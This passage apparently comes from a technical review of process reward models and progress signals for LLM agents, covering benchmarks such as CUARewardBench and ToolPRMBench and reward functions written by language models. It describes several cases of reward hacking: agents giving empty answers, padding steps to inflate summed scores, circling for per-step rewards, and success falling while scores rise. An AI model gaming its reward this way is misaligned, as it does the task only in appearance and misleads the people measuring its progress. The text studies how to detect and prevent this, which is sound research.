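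The labels used to train the scorer affect how it fails. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared a supervised scorer, trained on labelled steps, with an unsupervised one, trained without labels. With the supervised scorer, the agent began giving empty or extremely short answers around iteration 30. With the unsupervised scorer, the failure came around iteration 100, and the shortened answers still made sense. When the researchers used the supervised method to train a scorer on labels produced by the unsupervised one, the empty answers disappeared.

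In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, with predicted chances of success as the process reward. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82 to 70 percent, while its process reward on validation data kept rising. Choudhury also trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when the agent exploited one of them, but all their scores rose together.

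### When step rewards helped

The same project produced one of the clearest successes. Choudhury trained the scorer on runs by the current agent, trained the agent against it for a limited time, then collected new runs and trained a new scorer. A penalty kept each agent close to the previous version, whose runs the scorer was trained on. Over three rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 64.9 percent to 73.9, 85.8 and then 88.1 percent. Choosing the best of 16 proposed actions at every turn raised the final agent's success rate to 91.0 percent. The scorers still made mistakes, but the agent had less time to exploit each one.

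Training usually credits each step with the sum of the scores from that point on, so a model can gain by writing more steps of a kind that scores well. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) instead give each step the lowest score from that point on, except that steps after the worst one get zero. Suppose a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. Adding three more introductory steps worth 0.9 each would raise the sum from 1.9 to 4.6, but the minimum would stay at −0.5.

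With sums of step scores, training collapsed almost at once, and the model learned to think about problems without solving them. With minimums, the model did as well as one trained on checked final answers, in 30 percent as many training steps. A response with only one harmless step also has a high minimum, so the researchers needed further safeguards against very short responses. Their best model was trained using step scores plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems, and averaged 53.3 percent on five mathematics benchmarks. When the answer checker wrongly accepted long, repetitive responses as correct, training collapsed within five updates.

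Adding a second, more reliable estimate can also steady training on a noisy one. With only 10,000 runs to train the scorer, Choudhury's agent fell from 64 percent success to 32 percent before recovering. Another version took half of its training target from the advantage of each action under an existing agent, estimated from 70,000 of that agent's runs. Training was much steadier, and the new agent reached 82 percent success, compared with 65 percent for the existing agent.

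## How to test a progress signal

Fixing a progress signal by retraining a scorer every few rounds or collecting tens of thousands of extra runs takes a lot of work, so it is better to find the signal's faults before relying on it. The usual test compares the signal with true progress along successful runs, but it can miss the most damaging faults.

In the Sussman anomaly, block C starts on block A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest solution takes three moves, so each move makes a third of the true progress.

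| Position in the shortest solution | Share of conditions met | True progress |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| C on the table | 0 | 1/3 |
| B on C | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A on B | 1 | 1 |

The two columns have a correlation of about 0.94 and an EPIC error of about 0.17, where 0 means perfect agreement and about 0.71 means the numbers are unrelated. For comparison, StateFactory, which compares objects one at a time, averaged an error of 0.30 on its own benchmark. The share of conditions scores very well on both measures, but at the start it still gives 1/2 to the wrong move, B onto C, and 0 to the right one.

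A test that checks only whether a progress signal rises while an expert works doesn't show how the signal responds to a wrong move, because the expert never makes one. A program that counted the expert's steps would get a perfect result. An agent, however, has to use the signal to choose its next action from several possible ones.

### Comparing actions from the same state

A better test is to score the result of each possible action from the same state and check whether better actions get higher scores. With three blocks, a developer can do this for all thirteen arrangements, seven of which give the agent a choice of moves. When the score is the share of conditions met, a right move scores highest in two of the seven, a wrong move scores highest in three, and right and wrong moves tie for highest in the other two.

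An average over many comparisons can hide a fatal error. Along the shortest solution, there are nine comparisons between a right move and an alternative. The signal scores the right move higher in six, the same in two and lower in one. Counting ties as half, its accuracy is 78 percent. But the wrong ranking comes at the first move, so an agent that follows the signal goes wrong every time.

*Web-Shepherd* (2025), a project on judging web agents, therefore also measures how often a judge ranks the preferred action first at every step of a run. If a judge has a 90 percent chance of being right at each step, independent of the other steps, it is right at every step in only 35 percent of ten-step runs.

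On most websites, nobody can calculate how many steps remain, so researchers need labelled examples. *ToolPRMBench* has 984 pairs, each with a right action and a plausible wrong one. For some pairs, its researchers followed a reference solution up to a certain step and asked a model for the next action. For others, they let an agent attempt the whole task, then had a language model identify the first mistake in a failed run and propose a correction. Because the reference solution may not be the only good one, three models voted on whether the "right" action was better. In a sample of 100, these votes agreed with human judgement 96 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent, and many open models and general process reward models scored about 55 or lower.

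*Beyond Binary* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares more actions at once. Its benchmark, BBBench, covers about 31 possible actions on each phone screen and sorts them into four levels. If the task is to buy a black sweater, "Buy Now" is the best action, "Add to Cart" is inefficient but valid, opening the cart is a plausible error, and going back is unrelated. The table shows how often judges scored an action above one from the next level down. Guessing would give 50 percent.

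| Judge | Best over inefficient | Inefficient over plausible error | Plausible over unrelated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.7% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 59.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.9% | 47.2% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.3% | 46.9% | 57.6% |
| BBCritic-7B | 78.7% | 52.7% | 74.1% |

The middle column matters most for a progress signal, because an inefficient action still advances the task, while a plausible error doesn't. Every judge did worst in that column. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need this kind of breakdown to know whether they do.

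BBCritic-7B, Sun and colleagues' own judge, scores actions by their cosine similarity to the instruction. It barely beat guessing in the middle column. Yet letting it choose among candidate actions raised an agent's success on AndroidWorld, a set of live phone tasks, from 25.5 to 30.2 percent. Most screens offer few inefficient but valid actions, so a judge can be useful on average even if it can't recognise them.

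### Mistakes that look reasonable

Pairs of single actions don't test whether a judge can find the mistake in a long run. *CUARewardBench* (2025) uses 346 steps taken by agents operating desktop software. A step is good if it raises the run's chance of success and bad if it lowers that chance. The annotators looked for good steps that weren't obvious and bad steps that seemed reasonable, including bad steps in successful runs and good steps in failed ones. A judge that approved every step would be right 52.6 percent of the time.

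The best single model in the original tests was right 67.9 percent of the time. The table shows later results from *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Judge | Correct overall | Good steps approved | Bad steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shown the run up to the step | 77.7% | 92.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5, shown the whole run | 74.9% | 64.8% | 86.0% |
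| Shang and colleagues' method | 81.3% | 87.8% | 73.9% |

The second GPT-5 judge could see what happened after each step, which helps explain why it caught more bad ones, since a harmful click can look sensible until its effects appear. The two judges also had different instructions, which may also have contributed. Shang and colleagues first divide the run into groups of steps that serve the same subgoal. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, then scores each step within its group and multiplies that score by a second score for the group's contribution to the task. Accuracy fell to 73.7 percent when they used fixed blocks of five screenshots instead of subgoal groups.

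When most steps are good, accuracy can make a judge look more useful than it is. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUAStepBench, a benchmark in which people labelled all 5,634 steps of a set of runs. Only about 500 were errors, so a judge that approved every step would be right about 91 percent of the time. The paper therefore measures what share of the errors a judge finds and what share of its alarms are correct, and combines the two in an F1 score.

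Their best system found 43.0 percent of the errors, and 48.7 percent of its alarms were correct, for an F1 of 45.7. Shang and colleagues' method found more errors, 57.2 percent, but only 30.6 percent of its alarms were correct, for an F1 of 39.9.

Errors are rare, which explains much of the drop. On CUARewardBench, this method caught 73.9 percent of bad steps and wrongly flagged 12.2 percent of good ones. If those rates held among 1,000 steps with 89 errors, it would flag 66 bad steps and 111 good ones, so only 37 percent of its alarms would be correct. Penalising every flagged step would then punish more good steps than bad ones. CUAStepBench is also hard by design, because Wan and colleagues kept runs whose outcome was unclear from the screenshots.

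*AgentProcessBench* covers agents that use tools, with 8,509 human-labelled steps from 1,000 runs. The best judge it tested, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6 percent of steps correctly but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8 percent of runs. Once an agent makes a mistake, the benchmark labels every step that depends on it as wrong until the agent corrects it. A judge can therefore label many later steps correctly without finding the first error.

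These labels also show that a run's outcome is a poor label for its steps. In τ²-Bench's simulated customer-service tasks, 47.3 percent of steps in failed runs were correct, and 8.0 percent of steps in successful runs were wrong. The share of correct steps can also mislead. The weakest agent had a fairly high share because it often gave up early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

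### Near misses and work that has to be undone

A test set also needs runs that fail because of one detail. In CUARewardBench, an agent had to strike through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge, GLM-4.5V, accepted the result. GLM-4.5V made 53 wrong verdicts on whole runs. CUARewardBench attributes 36 percent of them to faulty reasoning and 30 percent to misreading the screen. Occasionally the screenshots didn't show the necessary evidence, such as whether an image file had shrunk below the required 600 kilobytes.

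Failed runs are often longer or messier than successful ones, so a judge may learn to recognise these differences instead of the mistake. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reduces this problem by pairing each better run with a worse whole run of similar length and format.

Developers should report results separately for tasks that require undoing something, because these tasks can be too rare to affect the average much. If they provide 5 percent of the comparisons, a signal that gets all of those wrong and 95 percent of the others right still scores about 90 percent overall.

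Dead ends need a separate test, such as scoring the order with the green speaker under both versions of the online shop's rules. A signal that rates the closed order as highly as the open one doesn't reflect what the agent can still do.

### Leaving the training data behind

A judge may do well because the test resembles its training data. Two versions of a judge trained by imitation for *ToolPRMBench* lost 20.4 and 13.6 percent of their accuracy on data outside their training distribution. A version trained by reinforcement learning improved on data both inside and outside its training distribution.

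A specialised judge trained on 43 tasks in the Chrome browser was right 54.9 percent of the time on CUARewardBench, which covers ten kinds of software. The general model it was built from was right 55.8 percent of the time. The training may have helped in Chrome, but it did not improve accuracy across the benchmark.

Overlap between a judge's training data and a benchmark can also make comparisons between judges unfair. *OS-Oracle* (2025) introduced both a judge and a benchmark of 738 proposed actions, half of them right. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that the benchmark comes from the same data sources as that judge's training examples. The OS-Oracle judge did better overall than the 2026 paper's critic, which had not trained on those sources. On web tasks, however, the critic was right 65.6 percent of the time and the OS-Oracle judge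 62.2 percent.

*From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) leaves out the part of a web benchmark that resembles the judges' training data. It also tests whether the judges help agents complete tasks. Using one judge to choose actions raised two agents' success rates by 9.4 and 6.3 points.

### Measuring again after optimisation

All these tests use runs by agents that have not been trained on the signal. Training changes what the agent does, so after training, a developer has to compare the signal with the real outcome again on new tasks.

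Wan and colleagues trained some agents on their judge's scores and others on the official checks of OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, then measured both with the official checks. On held-out tasks, the agents trained on the judge's scores had a success rate 3.3 percentage points higher than the others, averaged over two models and three groups of tasks, with a standard error of 1.15 points.

With one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, results on the training tasks and on held-out tasks favored different signals. Training on the official checks gave a success rate of 56.2 percent on the training tasks, against 48.9 percent for training on a judge. On held-out tasks, the rates were 30.2 percent with the checks and 31.6 percent with the judge. Agents trained on two other judges did 4.5 and 5 points worse on held-out tasks than those trained on the official checks, so replacing a check with a judge is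 not generally safe.

Shang and colleagues' step scores also helped in training, despite the many false alarms. Across three applications, agents trained with the scores succeeded 34.5 percent of the time, against 30.4 percent for agents trained on the outcome alone. The method adds the step scores to the outcome reward, so a wrongly flagged step in a successful run can still receive credit.

### Reward functions written by language models

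*When LLM Reward Design Fails* builds this kind of check into reward design. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads a task description and writes a Python function that gives an agent intermediate rewards. A short training run then shows what the agent learns from the function. The language model receives the results and can revise the function up to three times before the full training run.

The main tests use small grid worlds. In LavaGap, the agent has to get past lava. In DoorKey, it needs a key to open a door on the way to the goal. The table shows average success rates over ten training runs.

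| Task | No shaping | First version | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |

Shaping helped most where the agent rarely succeeded without it. In LavaGap and FourRooms, even the revised rewards did worse than no shaping. On DoorKey-8×8, some of the first versions of the rewards led to nearly perfect agents and others to agents that almost always failed.

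An early version of the progress signal for DoorKey gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent collected this reward by circling, much like the bicycle that rode in circles, and reached the goal only about 5 percent of the time.

To detect such cases, an alarm goes off when the average reward in the short training run is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 percent. The language model then receives a warning that the agent may be collecting rewards without completing the task. If both numbers are below 0.1, another warning indicates that the shaping may be too weak.

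The main alarm can go off while an agent is still learning. Suppose the function gives 0.5 for picking up the key and 0.5 for opening the door. An agent that has learned both but rarely reaches the goal averages about 1, which triggers the alarm even though the reward is working. In KeyCorridor, removing the alarm raised the success rate from 71 to 100 percent, though each figure comes from only three runs. The researchers conclude that the alarm probably prompted unnecessary revisions there.

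The alarm failed more clearly on simulated running and hopping robots. These tasks have no success criterion, so the program recorded a success rate of zero, while the reward could reach about 2,000. The alarm therefore went off at every revision, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. Checking whether the robot's reward was falling or flat ended these false alarms but did not reliably improve the results.

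The alarm can also miss a real problem. The process reward for Choudhury's ALFWorld agent kept rising while its success rate fell, but the alarm would not have gone off because the success rate stayed far above 20 percent. A developer would have to plot both numbers over time to notice the problem.

The alarm may also have contributed little to the improvements. Every revision prompt included a fixed list of common failures, such as rewarding every step, misunderstanding the action codes and making bonuses too small. The researchers tested what happened without the warnings, and then without the list as well.

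| Information given for the revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Training results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, fixed list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list accounts for most of the difference between the first and last rows. The further gain from the warnings was not statistically clear on either task.

In a stricter comparison, the language model received the list and a complete description of the environment before writing its first version. Haiku's first versions reached 79.2 percent on DoorKey-8×8 and 52.1 percent on KeyCorridor. Revising them with warnings raised the DoorKey-8×8 result to 94.6 percent but lowered the KeyCorridor result to 46.5 percent. Across three language models and both tasks, none of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

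Another method used no warnings. Haiku wrote two functions and then revised the better one twice. With the same number of model calls and the same amount of training, this method reached 98.4 percent on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7 percent on KeyCorridor. Both figures were higher than for revision with warnings, though again the differences were not statistically clear.
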